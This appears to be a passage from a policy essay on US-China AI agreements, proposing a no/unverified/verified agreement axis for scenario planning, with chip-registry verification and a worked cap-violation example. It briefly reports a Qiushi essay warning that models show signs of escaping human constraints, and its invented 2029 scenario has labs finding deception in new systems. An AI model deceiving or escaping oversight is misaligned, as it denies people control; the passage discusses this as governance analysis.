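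Dario Amodei's plan is a form of unilateral restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggests that a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The plan could help diplomacy by showing that the United States is willing to restrain its own laboratories, but it wouldn't bind China unless China adopted a similar one.

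The *Qiushi* essay is evidence that some people in the Chinese system take loss of control seriously. It warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But a warning in a party journal doesn't show that the government is ready to admit inspectors.

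Whether a cooperative future is "implausible" therefore depends on the form of cooperation. After 2026, a scenario in which the rivals discuss AI accidents or accept a shared principle for military use is no longer implausible. Augmented Growth, published in June and set in 2030, had described humans being involved in most military uses of AI, and Trump and Xi endorsed a similar principle five months later. The outcome is also close to what Stokes and Remler at CNAS recommended before the May summit.

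A verified limit on development remains unlikely in the near term. The American president opposes slowing down, and neither government has announced inspections of the other's AI. But a judgment about diplomacy can quickly become outdated, as the events of November showed six months after Ferguson's paper.

### Adding one axis

A planner could separate these possibilities with an axis that has three values: no agreement, an unverified agreement and a verified agreement. An agreement would count as verified if its checks could expose a serious violation soon enough for the other side to respond. By this test, the treaty in The Corked Bottle is unverified even though it has monitors.

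Applying the axis to all eight RAND futures would produce 24, which is too many. It is more practical to choose one or two important branches and write three versions of each. The technology and the leading countries stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the agreement. American export controls on chips show how much the answer can change a plan:

| Agreement | What export controls on chips might do |
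|---|---|
| None | Slow China's progress, but encourage it to make its own chips |
| Unverified | Preserve an American lead in case China cheats, but look to Beijing like a sign of bad faith |
| Verified | Push some chips into a black market that inspectors can't see, or serve as a penalty for countries that break the rules |

In the verified version, legal sales of registered chips might be safer for the United States than smuggling. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement along these lines. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would track it from owner to owner. Only countries that accepted international safeguards could import the chips, which would give countries a reason to comply. Belfield thinks the supply chain is concentrated enough for this. Many steps in making AI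 chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international supply controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The axis describes the kind of agreement, not whether it lasts, since a verified agreement can collapse after an election and an unverified one can hold for years because neither side wants to break it. Each version should therefore test the agreement without the writers deciding the result in advance.

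### What a fair restraint branch would specify

A branch in which rivals restrain themselves is fair if its writers give it as much detail as the race and subject it to the same scrutiny. It would have to answer at least these questions:

- Which countries and companies does the agreement bind, and does anyone outside it have the means to build dangerous AI?
- Does it limit chips, training, public release or military use, and which AI remains legal?
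- Why did each side sign? A deal that locked in an American lead might fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.
- What may inspectors see, and how quickly would they notice a violation?
- What happens when one side suspects cheating but can't prove it?
- How does the agreement adapt to new leaders and cheaper training methods?
- How does each side fare compared with a future without the agreement?

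An invented example shows how the answers fit together. In 2029, American and Chinese laboratories find the same signs of deception in their newest systems, and the two governments compare the results through the dialogue that began in 2026. Although no disaster has happened, they agree to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations and register their advanced chips. China can buy registered American chips as long as it complies, so the deal doesn't simply preserve the American lead.

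Auditors check the chips with a method that Belfield describes, sending a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. They can't see what a chip is computing, but one that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. In the third year of the agreement, 5,000 chips at a Chinese data center fail to answer. The operator blames faulty equipment, and the agreement allows 30 days for an investigation.

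Officials can now test whether a 30-day investigation is short enough. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 5,000 silent chips would need roughly 15 months to exceed the cap, so Washington could wait for the inspectors' report. But 100,000 silent chips would need only about 23 days, so the investigation would end about a week too late.
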